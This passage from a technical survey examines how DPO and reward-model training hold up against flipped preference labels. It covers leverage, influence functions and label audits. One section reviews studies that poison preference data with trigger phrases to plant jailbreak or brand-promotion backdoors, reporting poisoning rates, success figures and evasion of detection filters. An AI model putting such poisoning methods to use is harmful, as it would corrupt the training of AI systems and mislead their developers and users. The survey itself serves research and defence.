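PLC-DPO and RW-DPO kept their win rates steady even when 30% of labels were flipped, but probably not by finding the wrong labels. PLC-DPO blends each comparison with its reversal. At flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, the share of its correction that fell on flipped labels equaled the flip rate, as it would if it had corrected labels at random. RW-DPO was more selective, but it still flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones. The source of the gain is unclear. Discouraging overconfidence may not be enough to explain it, since conservative DPO also does that and did worse than DPO.

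### Gains that appear without any flips

Several robust methods beat DPO even without added label flips. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), for example, Pythia-2.8B trained on HH had a reward accuracy of 66.2% with Dr. DPO and 63.3% with DPO. With 40% of labels randomly flipped, Dr. DPO's lead shrank from 2.9 to 1.8 points (58.8% against 57.0%).

| Method and data | Lead over DPO without flips (points) | Lead at the highest flip rate (points) |
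|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO, HH | 2.9 | 1.8 (40% flips) |
| Sigmoid loss, HH | 1.3 | 2.5 (40% flips) |
| Sigmoid loss, UltraFeedback | 3.0 | 5.2 (40% flips) |
| PLC-DPO, UltraFeedback | 3.8 | 19.5 (30% flips) |
| RW-DPO, UltraFeedback | 2.8 | 20.6 (30% flips) |

The lead without flips could come from errors already in the data or from some other effect of the loss on training, so only the increase in the lead is evidence that the loss resists the added flips.

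That increase depends heavily on how much the flips harm DPO. With 30% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, DPO lost 3.3 points in the tests by Nishimori and colleagues and 15.5 in those by Luo and colleagues. The tests used different judges, reference responses and training settings. Luo and colleagues trained for two passes instead of one and set $\beta$ to 0.01 instead of 0.1. The lower $\beta$ lets the model move further from its reference model. Both choices may make wrong labels easier to memorize.

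*Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) reports the best results at every flip rate from 0% to 40% for ShaPO-R, but unlike the other methods in the comparison, ShaPO-R also learns from an external reward model that the flips do not affect. Its better results therefore do not show that its loss works better on the same data.

### Rare prompts under random flips

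Leverage does not depend on the labels, so random flips create no new high-leverage comparisons, and most flips fall on ordinary ones. They can still do serious damage in rare directions. Suppose $k$ comparisons of equal length are the only ones in some direction, and their original labels all favour the same side. At a flip rate of 20%, the probability that most of these labels are wrong is 20% for $k = 1$, 5.8% for $k = 5$ and 0.04% for $k = 25$. But if 1% of the test comparisons each depend on a single training label in this way, their errors lower overall accuracy by only 0.2 points, which is too little to notice in any of the experiments above.

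A study that flips labels at random could measure this damage by reporting accuracy separately for test comparisons with high and low leverage. None of the results above separates rare prompts from common ones. Afsharrad and colleagues divide their results by task, such as safety or reasoning, which does not show how rare a prompt was in training. Fujisawa and colleagues could have run a simple check on OASST1, because some of its 35 languages are much rarer than others, but they report a single win rate across all languages.

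Randomly flipped labels also have the constant flip rate that robust DPO, the symmetric losses and the Copas likelihood assume. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that real errors depend on the comparison and are more likely when the responses are similar. *ABC-Align* (2026), which trains only the last layer of a reward model on partly AI-labelled data, uses random flips to simulate an unbiased AI labeller. It also tests a real AI labeller, whose disagreements with humans are mostly about response style. If such a labeller consistently favours one style, its errors turn the reward vector towards that style, whereas random flips mostly shorten the vector.

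## Experiments with corruption aimed at unusual comparisons

Random flips rarely affect unusual comparisons, but an attacker can target them. Yang and colleagues ran the most direct test of this. They flipped the same number of labels in each of three ways: at random, on the comparisons with the longest feature differences, and to steer training towards a chosen policy. They then compared ordinary DPO with two defences of their own and four earlier robust methods.

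### Removing the comparisons whose flips would matter most

Both defences rank comparisons by how much flipping the label shifts the gradient. In DPO with fixed features, this shift is $\beta v$, by the constant-shift identity from *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, so the defences rank by its size, $s = \beta\lVert v\rVert$.

Trim-K removes the $K$ comparisons with the largest $s$, where $K$ is an upper limit on the number of false labels. Soft-Trim-K keeps them but gives the comparison at rank $r \le K$ the weight $e^{-(K+1-r)/\tau}$. In the main experiment, with $K = 48{,}000$ and $\tau = 20{,}000$, the longest feature difference gets a weight of 0.09, and the weights rise to 1 at rank $K$. Like Mallows' weights, both rules ignore the label and the residual.

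Yang and colleagues split the error into a defence bias, which comes from discarding correct data, and the effect of the flips that survive. Let $N$ be the number of comparisons, $s_{(j)}$ the $j$-th largest shift, and $\delta = s_{(K+1)}$ the largest shift left after trimming. If at most $K$ labels are false, the gradient under Trim-K differs from that of DPO on clean data by at most

$$\underbrace{\frac{K\delta + \sum_{j=1}^K s_{(j)}}{N}}_{\text{defence bias}} + \underbrace{\frac{K\delta}{N-K}}_{\text{surviving flips}}.$$

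This does not show that trimming beats ordinary DPO. Without a defence, $K$ flips move the gradient by at most $\sum_j s_{(j)}/N$, which is already part of the first term, so the limit for Trim-K is never lower than the limit for ordinary DPO. Trim-K can still do better in practice if its actual defence bias is far below this limit.

The theorem bounds the change in the weights by dividing by the curvature of the loss in its flattest direction. If only three of 10,000 comparisons have any component in some direction, and each of those components has length 1, the curvature in that direction is at most 0.000075 for $\beta = 1$. Dividing by it multiplies the bound by at least 13,000. The guarantee is therefore weakest when few comparisons have a component in some direction.

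### The same number of flips, aimed in different ways

The main experiment used 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset built from Reddit votes, with 384 fixed features from a small text encoder. In each attack, 48,000 labels (30%) were false. The table shows the KL divergence from the policy that DPO learns with clean labels, averaged over 5,000 held-out prompts with 100 candidate responses each. A lower figure means the policy is closer to the clean one, but its responses aren't necessarily better. "Penalty" is a quadratic penalty for moving away from the reference weights.

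| Method | No flips | Random flips | Longest differences flipped | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO, penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K, penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K, penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
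| Robust DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Wasserstein DPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KL-DPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

For ordinary DPO, flipping the longest feature differences did nearly four times as much damage as random flips, and the targeted attack did seven times as much.

Trim-K's 0.018 against flips of the longest differences is a best case. The attacker and the defender used the same ranking, so Trim-K removed all 48,000 false labels and no correct ones. What remains is the cost of losing 30% of the data, and Trim-K with the same $K$ also scored 0.018 when no labels were false. (In the table's no-flips column, $K$ is zero.)

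Trimming alone made the results worse under the targeted attack. Trim-K removed 48,000 comparisons, which included only 42% of the false labels. Trimming lowered the share of false labels from 30% to about 25%, but it also removed almost 28,000 correct comparisons with long feature differences, which could have countered the attack. The penalty alone lowered DPO's divergence from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding Trim-K lowered it only slightly further, to 0.118.

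Wasserstein DPO and KL-DPO, the two distributionally robust methods of Xu and colleagues, did best against the targeted attack, but their scores hardly differ between columns. A policy that barely changed from its reference policy would also score about the same in every column, so these results may reflect how little the methods learned from the labels.

### A bounded loss under aimed flips

Dr. DPO is the most relevant baseline because, with the setting used here, it amounts to the sigmoid loss, which is bounded. It matched DPO on clean data, but its divergence was 2.7 times DPO's when the longest differences were flipped and 3.7 times under the targeted attack. Yang and colleagues suggest that once the model starts to fit the false labels, it fits the correct comparisons that oppose them badly, and the loss then gives those comparisons less weight. The bisquare failed in the same way on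 the eleven points when its search started from the least squares line.

An MM-estimator avoids this by starting from a robust fit. Training here also started from a sensible policy, fitted to labels without flips, but DPO measures margins relative to that policy. Every margin was therefore zero at first, every label had a probability of one half, and Dr. DPO weighted all the labels equally. A good starting policy helps a redescending loss only if the margins include what the policy has already learned.

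Robust DPO did best under random flips and worst under the targeted attack. The amplification described earlier, which is 2.5-fold here at an assumed flip rate of 30%, explains both results. Under the targeted attack, robust DPO and Dr. DPO both ended with weights 54 to 58 units from the clean solution, farther than the attacker's target, which was 40 units away.

### Length is not leverage

Yang and colleagues rank comparisons by the length of $v$, not by leverage. Trim-K would therefore keep the lone comparison about a chemical formula if its $v$ were short, and it would remove a comparison with a long $v$ even if thousands of others pointed the same way. The experiment does not include a ranking by leverage, so it cannot show whether such a ranking would have caught more of the targeted flips.

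To test whether the length ranking helped, they also removed the same number of comparisons at random, with the penalty in place. Compared with random removal, removal by length gave a divergence that was lower by 0.028 when the longest differences were flipped and by 0.009 under the targeted attack, but higher by 0.009 with no false labels and by 0.004 with random flips. Comparisons with longer differences carry more information, so removing them does more harm when their labels are correct.

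The features also make the 30% attack more severe than its nominal rate suggests. In 22% of the comparisons, the two responses had identical features, probably because the encoder reads only the first 256 tokens and a long prompt leaves no room for the response. These comparisons don't affect the fit. The attack flipped the 48,000 comparisons with the largest feature differences, so it reversed 38% of the comparisons that do affect the fit.

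Smaller experiments with 6,000 comparisons each from SHP, HH and UltraFeedback repeated the targeted attack at flip rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%. Trim-K without the penalty did worse than DPO in 11 of the 12 cases and tied in the other. A further test kept the flip rate at 20% and tuned $K$ by comparing each policy with the clean policy, which a real defender would not have. For the two defences without the penalty, the tuned $K$ was 0 (no trimming) in 16 of 18 runs.

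The constant-shift identity does not hold for neural policies. A flip shifts their gradient by $\beta$ times the difference between the gradients of the two log-probabilities, and this difference changes during training. Yang and colleagues tested a network with eight hidden units on fixed text features. With 30% targeted flips, the divergence was 0.213 for DPO, 0.297 for Trim-K, 0.141 for DPO with the penalty and 0.115 for Trim-K with the penalty. Recomputing the ranking every 500 steps lowered the last figure to 0.106. The pattern is the same as with fixed features, but results from a network this small are weak evidence about a full language model.

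### Errors that depend on the comparison

Errors can also concentrate on certain comparisons without an attacker, for instance because people find some pairs hard to judge. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, simulated such errors on six robot tasks. A program labeled which of two short movement sequences had the higher true reward, and the researchers then made 10% to 40% of the labels wrong.

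The experiments mainly tested RIME, which filters labels by their residuals, but also PEBBLE, which has no filter. RIME keeps labels close to the reward model's prediction and reverses some of those that strongly contradict it. The table shows in how many of the 24 combinations of task and error rate errors aimed at unusual comparisons gave a lower average return than random flips at the same rate.

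| Where the errors fall | Worse than random flips, RIME | Worse than random flips, PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of similar movements | 18 | 9 |
| Pairs the reward model is least sure about | 19 | 11 |
| Pairs that are similar and uncertain | 20 | 6 |
| Pairs that differ greatly in force or movement | 9 | 13 |

RIME is good at removing random flips, many of which contradict a clear prediction, but a false label on an uncertain pair doesn't produce an unusual residual. In a hammering task with 20% errors, RIME had a higher return than PEBBLE under random flips (2,616 against 1,608) but a lower one when the errors fell on uncertain pairs (1,212 against 1,811). Each average covers only five runs with large spreads, so individual comparisons are unreliable, but the overall pattern fits the theory.

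Of these categories, pairs with large physical differences come closest to high leverage, and RIME often handled errors on them more easily than random flips. Li and colleagues suggest that the filter learns to recognize these errors because they all involve large forces. This resembles the case of long feature differences along the reward direction, where plenty of other data contradict a false label. The explanation does not cover a pair that is unusual in a way no other pair in the data shares.

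Weighting pairs by their features helped when the researchers knew which kind of error to expect. In a walking task with errors on pairs of similar movements, they dropped the most similar pairs before training, up to the known error rate, and consistently did better than RIME alone. This method requires knowing the type and rate of error, which the labels do not provide.

Errors on similar pairs can also be fairly harmless. When a small vision-language model judged images of a pole balancing on a cart, 46% of its labels were wrong, mostly for nearly identical images. The resulting policy had a return of −201 (higher is better), compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was flipped at random.

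### A rare phrase in the prompt

An attacker can also create a rare direction by adding a phrase to some prompts and reversing their labels. The phrase's own effect on the reward cancels in a comparison because both responses share the prompt. But the model can still learn to score harmful responses above harmless ones when the phrase is present, and only the poisoned comparisons provide data on that effect. This is nearly the same as the earlier case, in which corrupted comparisons are the only data in their direction.

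Rando and Tramèr (2023) tested this in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, using the roughly 42,500 harmlessness comparisons in the HH dataset. The table shows how often a reward model based on LLaMA-2 7B gave the safer response the higher reward.

| Share of comparisons poisoned | Accuracy without the phrase | Accuracy with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% |
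| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

With only 212 poisoned comparisons, the model favoured the harmful response more often than not when the phrase was present. At 5% poisoning, accuracy with the phrase was close to 26.7%, the value expected if the phrase reversed every judgement of the clean model. Accuracy without the phrase did not fall, so an ordinary test would miss the problem. Poisoning the comparisons with the largest difference in harmfulness, instead of random ones, did not strengthen the attack at 0.5%, where accuracy with the phrase was 49.1%. At that share, the presence of a common phrase seems to matter more than which comparisons contain it.

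The effect was weaker in language models trained on these rewards. Rando and Tramèr found that about 5% of the comparisons had to be poisoned for the effect to survive reinforcement learning. This fell to 3% if training lasted two passes instead of one, or if the attack covered a single topic. They did not test a defence.

*Best-of-Venom* (2024) instead inserted comparisons whose responses named a company or group, without adding a phrase to the prompt. These made up 1% of the SHP comparisons and 4.6% of the HH comparisons. On HH, the poisoned reward models scored a response that mentioned the name in the intended tone above the original better response 88% of the time, compared with 22% for a clean model. Their accuracy on ordinary comparisons was unchanged. The paper also tested a possible defence, using a clean reward model to re-rank the poisoned language model's responses. The clean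 model chose few responses that mentioned the name until most of the available responses did, so the paper recommends a trusted or separate source of data for the reward model.

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) trained 22 language models with DPO on HH data in which 3% of the comparisons were poisoned. When a prompt contained the trigger phrase, the models' mentions of a target name rose by 0.7 to 82 percentage points, averaged over four names. Without the phrase, the change was below 3 points for every model but one. For Llama-3-8B, mentions of one name rose by 6.7 points when the phrase was "please" and by 96.6 points when it was an out-of-place word in capitals. Many clean prompts also contain "please", and their comparisons contradict the poisoned ones, but few comparisons do so when the word appears only in poisoned prompts.

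*Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) reports that attacks on DPO using a trigger phrase needed to corrupt as little as 0.5% of the data when the attacker selected the comparisons. Attacks without a trigger phrase needed about 25%, even with selection. The published version, *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (2025), puts the minimum for reinforcement learning with a separate reward model at 4%, close to the figure that Rando and Tramèr found.

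More recent work studies triggers that are not fixed phrases. *GREAT* (2025) studies attacks that are also triggered by phrases absent from the poisoned data. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the comparisons in a DPO dataset, using a topic as the trigger instead of a phrase. The models learned the false preference, but it only partly carried over to their answers to new prompts. The paper suggests that this is because DPO trains the difference between two responses and does not directly make the poisoned one more likely.

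### Losses and filters against a rare phrase

Of these rare-phrase tests, only the one by Fu and colleagues compares several losses. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on HH with a phrase meant to make responses less helpful or less harmless. The table averages the two attacks. A larger drop with the phrase means a more successful attack, and the last column shows how far scores moved without the phrase.

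| Loss | Drop with the phrase | Change without the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 30.0 | 6.5 |
| Robust DPO | 28.6 | 4.9 |
| SLiC-HF | 28.4 | 4.6 |
| SimPO | 27.6 | 4.3 |
| IPO | 22.7 | 11.6 |

Robust DPO barely helped. IPO helped most, but it also changed the model more when the phrase was absent. Its squared loss pulls each margin towards a fixed target, so it reduces margins that are too large. Conservative DPO also reduces margins that are too large, and it had the smallest error on the three unopposed false labels.

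All five losses keep growing for strongly contradicted labels, and none of these studies tested a bounded loss or a leverage weight against a rare phrase. The nearest evidence comes from *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), in which users' feedback taught a model false information without a special phrase. It compared DPO with KTO, which learns from ratings of single responses and has a sigmoid loss that levels off. With 10% of 2,000 comparisons poisoned, DPO produced effects comparable to KTO's, and the paper concludes that the weakness does not depend on the particular loss. KTO's bounded loss gave no clear protection here, but two losses are not enough to establish the paper's conclusion in general.

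There is little reason to expect a bounded loss to do better against a rare phrase, because few other comparisons pull the fit the other way, so the poisoned ones end up with small residuals. There is also no particular reason to expect Trim-K to catch them, because a phrase can make the direction of $v$ unusual without making $v$ long.

Leverage scores could also miss the poisoned comparisons. If the reward model of Rando and Tramèr were a linear fit on 4,096 features, the average leverage score would be about 0.096. A direction shared only by the 212 poisoned comparisons would add 1 to the sum of all the scores, or about 0.005 per poisoned comparison, which is too little to stand out. The uncertainty weights of Di and colleagues would also become high for such a group after enough repetitions. A defender with a trusted dataset could do better by measuring distance relative to the spread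 of that dataset. The trusted data would have almost no spread in the shared direction, so the poisoned comparisons would look extreme.

Filters that look for anomalies in the data have not solved the problem so far. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* reports that its attacks evaded existing detection methods. Searching for one repeated phrase may not be enough either. Fu and colleagues poisoned comparisons whose prompts gave the current year as 2024 or 2025, while clean prompts gave 2022 or 2023. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for the clean years and 27 for the poisoned ones. It was also low for 2026 (28) and 2027 (32), which never appeared in the training prompts.

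## Measurements on trained reward models and real preference data

The poisoning experiments show what an attacker can do by creating a rare direction, but not how often real preference data contain high-leverage comparisons or how much such comparisons matter in a trained network. Measuring this requires a version of leverage for models that learn their features.

### Leverage when the network learns its features

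Let $g_i$ be the gradient of comparison $i$'s margin with respect to all the network's weights. It takes the place of the feature difference $v$, and the leverage score becomes

$$h_i = g_i^\top\Big(\sum_j g_j g_j^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} g_i,$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on the weights. Without a penalty, the score is of little use in a large network. If the gradients of all the comparisons are linearly independent, which is possible once there are more weights than comparisons, every score tends to 1 as $\lambda$ goes to zero. Scores differ only if a penalty or a short training run limits how far the weights can move.

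A version that takes less compute treats everything below the last layer as fixed and uses the difference between the two responses' last-layer activations as $v$. *When Distance Distracts* compares the length of this difference with the length of the whole gradient, which is never shorter because it includes the difference as one of its parts. The correlation between the two lengths was 0.93 for Gemma-2B. For Llama-3.2-3B it was 0.68 at the start of training, when last-layer length explained less than half of the variation in the whole gradient's length, and 0.93 after some training.

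These correlations concern only the length of the gradients. The paper leaves their direction to future work, so it doesn't show whether a comparison whose gradient has a unique direction in the last layer also has one in the whole network.

It does test a weight based on length, in a method called NormBT that multiplies each comparison's loss by $\mu/\lVert v\rVert$, where $\mu$ is a running average of the lengths. Like a Mallows weight, this factor does not depend on the label or the residual. In training runs with five seeds on 40,000 comparisons, NormBT raised average RewardBench accuracy by 1.5 points. Accuracy rose by 5.2 points on reasoning, where the two responses may differ by a single error and $v$ tends to be short, and fell by only 0.2 points on safety. Giving less weight to the comparisons with the longest $v$ therefore did little harm on ordinary data.

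But NormBT also gives more weight to comparisons with a short $v$, and doubles the weight of one with half the average length. A lone comparison with a short $v$ and a false label would gain influence. According to the paper, the method may amplify noise in pairs of nearly identical responses.

### Why normalised activations do not cap leverage

Many language models rescale their activations so that every vector has about the same length. With 4,096 features that length is 64, apart from learned scaling factors, so the difference between two feature vectors is at most 128 long. As with the lone comparison about a chemical formula, this limit on length does not limit leverage. Suppose 9,999 comparisons have $v = (1, 0)$ and one has $v = (0, s)$. Without a penalty, the lone comparison has a leverage score of 1 for any nonzero $s$, while each of the others has a score of about 0.0001. With a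 penalty of strength 1, the lone comparison's score is $s^2/(s^2+1)$, which rises from about 0.0001 at $s = 0.01$ to above 0.9999 at the maximum length of 128.

Normalisation made little difference in practice either. *When Distance Distracts* added a normalisation step before the reward layer, and average RewardBench accuracy stayed at 72.25%. The step stabilised the overall scale of the activations but did not remove the differences in length between comparisons.

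The choice of features matters more than their scale. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studies small changes to prompts and responses that reverse a reward model's preference, including a trigger word planted by poisoning. The changed pairs looked almost the same as ordinary pairs in the raw activations, but they stood out clearly after a sparse autoencoder converted the activations into longer lists of mostly zero entries.

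No invertible linear transformation could have this effect on leverage. If an invertible matrix $A$ replaces every $v$ with $Av$, the spread matrix changes to match, and the unpenalized scores stay the same. The autoencoder's transformation is nonlinear, so it can make a previously ordinary comparison unusual. However, the detector in this paper learned from labelled examples of the changes, whereas a defender computing leverage scores would not know which changes to look for.

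### When the network fits every training comparison

If a large network trains for long enough to fit all its comparisons, true and false labels both have small residuals. At a margin of 8 the residual is 0.0003, so R3M's cap of 0.1 no longer affects any comparison, and the extra weight in Hölder-DPO is above 0.999 for all of them. A residual-based loss can therefore make a difference only earlier in training, while the model still assigns low probabilities to the false labels.

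Leverage weights have a similar problem. When a least squares fit passes through every point, all residuals are zero, so positive weights don't change the fit. With the logistic loss, a weight delays the effect of a false label. The table shows how far training moves the coefficient in the wrong direction when a false label has a feature difference of length 1 in a direction that no other comparison shares. Training time is the number of small steps times their size.

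| Training time | Full weight | Weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 11.5 |

At time 1,000, the model already gives the false label a probability of 99.0% with the lower weight and 99.9% with full weight. The lower weight gives lasting protection only when combined with a penalty or early stopping.

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, describe the evidence on reweighting in deep learning as mixed. They also prove a positive result for linear regression with more features than observations, where the fit matches every observation it uses. In their model, about half the labels are wrong by an amount $\delta$, and an ideal search picks the subset of the data that gives the lowest error on a few trusted observations. As $\delta$ grows, the search almost always picks a subset with only correct labels, if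 there are enough of them. Positive weights fail in this setting, but the search succeeds because it gives false labels a weight of exactly zero. However, the error in a preference label is bounded, and nobody could search all subsets of a real dataset.

The best evidence for bounded losses in this setting is Nishimori and colleagues' digit experiment, where the sigmoid and ramp losses reduced the harm from memorized labels. That benefit probably depends on other comparisons contradicting the false label, so it would not extend to a comparison whose direction no other comparison shares.

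Many reward models train for only a few passes over their data and may never fit all of it. Driss and colleagues and *When Distance Distracts* both used a single pass, so their results are more relevant to ordinary practice than to networks that have memorized all their training data.

### Which comparisons affect a trained reward model

An influence function can estimate how giving a comparison more weight would change the loss on a validation set. If $H$ is the curvature matrix of the training loss and $L_{\text{val}}$ the validation loss, the estimate for a comparison with margin $m$ and gradient $g$ is

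$$\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}^\top H^{-1} g,$$

and a positive value means that the comparison does harm. The estimate combines the residual with $H^{-1}g$, which is large in directions that few comparisons share, and then counts only the effect on the validation data.

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) and *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) approximated this quantity. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) measured a related quantity, susceptibility, by sampling many sets of weights near the trained ones and recording whether the loss on a comparison rose and fell with the loss on a benchmark. Driss and colleagues instead differentiated through long stretches of the training run.

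| Study | Data and model | Change to the data | Main result | What the influential comparisons were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | HH, 15,000 comparisons, Llama-3-8B | None; people inspected the 100 most harmful | 47 mislabelled, against 13 of 100 random ones | About half mislabelled; rarity not measured |
| Fein and Aranguiz-Dias | Reddit summaries, about 8,500 comparisons, Llama-3.2-1B | 10% removed | Accuracy up 1.5%, not significant | Not checked |
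| Wang and colleagues | Skywork, 74,508 comparisons, Gemma 2 9B | All reweighted, 5.3% of labels reversed | Up 14.2 points on hard pairs, down 0.4 overall | One important group was unusual, with plausible labels |
| Driss and colleagues | Arena, 155,577 comparisons, Qwen2.5-0.5B | All reweighted | Loss on science and coding down from 0.663 to 0.557 | Individual labels not checked |

Of the 100 comparisons Min and colleagues inspected, 38 had correct labels and 15 were ties. The validation set favoured concise responses, so a correct label could count as harmful because the better response was long.

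Min and colleagues also tested detection directly, by reversing 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses. They measured how often a detector ranked a reversed label above an untouched one, where 50% is chance. Influence functions achieved 80%, while Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a comparison lies from the validation data relative to their spread, achieved about 60%. The poor result for Mahalanobis distance is expected because, like leverage, it measures how unusual a comparison is, and the mislabelled comparisons were not unusual, since nearly every pair of responses differs in length.

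The study by Fein and Aranguiz-Dias provides little evidence about unusual prompts, because they discarded the original posts and kept only the summaries. With 1,000 test pairs, the 95% margin of error on each accuracy is about 3 points, twice the reported gain. They also compared influence functions with gradient similarity, which leaves out the factor $H^{-1}$. Removing the comparisons with the most harmful gradient-similarity scores helped no more than removing comparisons at random. Both methods identified largely the same comparisons as worst, so the difference in their results could be noise rather than a sign that shared and unshared directions need different treatment.

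Reweighting the Skywork data raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs, in which the worse response is longer or more heavily formatted, from 42.4% to 56.6%. Accuracy on easy pairs fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. Wang and colleagues had used the same benchmark to compute the weights. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, which they also consulted when choosing settings, fell by 1.4 points.

The clearest example in these studies of harm from giving unusual comparisons less weight involves prompts that a model should answer instead of refusing, where accuracy on easy pairs fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced most of the damage to 2,112 comparisons, 2.8% of the data, in which the preferred response was an answer at least twice as long as a rejected refusal. These comparisons had received an average weight of 0.27, and 27% of their labels had been reversed. Setting their weights back to 1 reduced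 the loss of accuracy from 44.1 points to 13.3 and kept the gain on hard pairs. The group behaved like good leverage points, since a small share of the data supplied much of the evidence about when not to refuse, although nobody computed its leverage scores.

The same weights raised accuracy on hard pairs by 16.0 points in Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 in Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 in Llama 3.1 8B. A comparison's importance seems to depend partly on the features a model family learns.

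In Driss and colleagues' experiments, the relevance of the comparisons probably mattered more than label errors. Before reweighting, their model barely beat guessing on science and coding, where always answering "50%" gives a loss of 0.693. A linear function of text embeddings can recognize kinds of comparison but not isolated wrong labels, yet its weights worked about as well as a separate weight for each comparison. When they added 10,000 examples that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or attackers, the weights on these examples fell during optimization. But reweighting's lead over the best selection method was almost the same with the flagged examples (0.028) as without them (0.025).

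They also found that keeping only the data that seems best can create a new bias. The preferred response was the shorter one in 40% of all comparisons, but in 81% of the comparisons that TracIn, a gradient-based method, ranked in the top 10%. A model trained on that top 10% had a loss of 1.74, far worse than guessing.

### What influence estimates can miss

The validation set limits what an influence estimate can show. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias used 100 random validation pairs. A kind of comparison that makes up 0.1% of the data has a 90% chance of being absent from such a sample. If the validation data don't involve the features of such comparisons at all, their estimated influence is zero.

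Influence functions also describe the effect of small changes in weight, so they can understate the effect of a group. The three unopposed false labels with $v = (0, 10)$ and a small penalty moved the second coefficient to 0.62. The influence function predicts that removing one of them lowers the coefficient by 0.029, close to the true change of about 0.035. Any one of the labels is enough to keep the coefficient from falling far, so removing all three lowers it by the full 0.62, while the three predictions add up to only 0.086.

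### A quarter of HH labels flagged as wrong

Fujisawa and colleagues used Hölder-DPO to audit HH without adding any flips. Using Phi-2, a small language model, they estimated that about 25% of the labels were wrong. Removing the comparisons with the least likely labels raised the win rates of all the training methods they tested. Ordinary DPO and Dr. DPO did better on the filtered data than Hölder-DPO did on the full data.

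The filter clearly removed something unhelpful, but the estimate of 25% does not follow from this. Simplifying their formula for the default setting $\gamma = 2$ gives

$$\text{estimated share of wrong labels} = 1 - \frac{\overline{p}\;\overline{p^2}}{\overline{p^3}},$$

where $p$ is the fitted probability of a recorded label and the bars denote averages over the dataset. The formula uses nothing except how much these probabilities vary.

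Suppose annotators split 75–25 on every comparison, none of their labels is a mistake, and the model fits the split exactly. The estimate is then 15%. If the model becomes certain of the majority answer, as the Hölder-DPO loss encourages, the estimate rises to 25%. The estimate can be positive even when the model ranks every pair correctly. For example, it is 12% if half the labels have a fitted probability of 0.55 and half 0.95.

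Other audits rely on a separate reward model. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) checks the order of recorded preferences with FsfairX, whose training data included HH, SHP and UltraFeedback. If FsfairX learned a false label from one of these datasets, it may confirm that label when auditing the same dataset. The results also depend on which reward model is used, since a Skywork model contradicted some recorded labels more strongly than FsfairX did.

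### Why disagreement is not error

The 25% estimate seems to fit the 63% agreement between researchers and annotators on HH labels that Wu cites. But very different situations can produce that agreement rate:

- Every comparison is a matter of judgement on which people honestly split about 75–25.
- Every comparison has one right answer, and each person gets it wrong about 25% of the time.
- About 26% of comparisons have an obvious answer, and people choose at random on the rest.

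In the first situation, the model learns from the minority labels how strong the preference is. In the second, a filter should remove about a quarter of the labels. In the third, most labels are neither right nor wrong. Collecting several labels for each comparison would identify the third situation but could not distinguish the first two, because both give a 75–25 split.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that people make preference judgements under particular instructions, time pressure and cultural assumptions, so reasonable annotators may disagree. In the random HH sample that Min and colleagues inspected, people judged 13 of the 100 labels wrong and another 18 comparisons tied. That 13% is about half the Hölder-DPO estimate, but the sample was small and came only from the helpfulness part of HH. Driss and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash, acting as a judge,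 agreed with the human label on 68% of Arena comparisons. Either the model or the human could be wrong on the rest, so the disagreements do not show how many labels are wrong.

### How a likelihood filter can remove rare, correct prompts

A label can have a low fitted probability because it is false, because people disagree, or because the model has not learned much about that kind of prompt. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 comparisons has three groups:

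| Group | Number | Fitted probability of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Common prompts, correct labels | 7,000 | 0.95 |
| Rare prompts, correct labels | 2,000 | 0.50 |
| Common prompts, false labels | 1,000 | 0.05 |

The formula above estimates that 16% of the labels are wrong, so the filter removes the 1,600 least likely labels. These include all 1,000 false labels and 600 correct labels on rare prompts, which is 30% of that group. With longer training, the network may fit the rare prompts individually. The filter would then keep their correct labels, but also any false ones.

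The comparisons that Fujisawa and colleagues removed from HH did cluster on one kind of prompt. Many involved harmful requests that a model should refuse, but both responses provided information. Annotators may have ranked these pairs inconsistently because neither response was acceptable. An overall win rate does not show whether removing them made the trained models better or worse at handling harmful requests.

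### The missing leverage distribution

No published study appears to report the distribution of leverage scores in a preference dataset. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) proposes ways to compare preference datasets and notes that little is known about why one is better than another.

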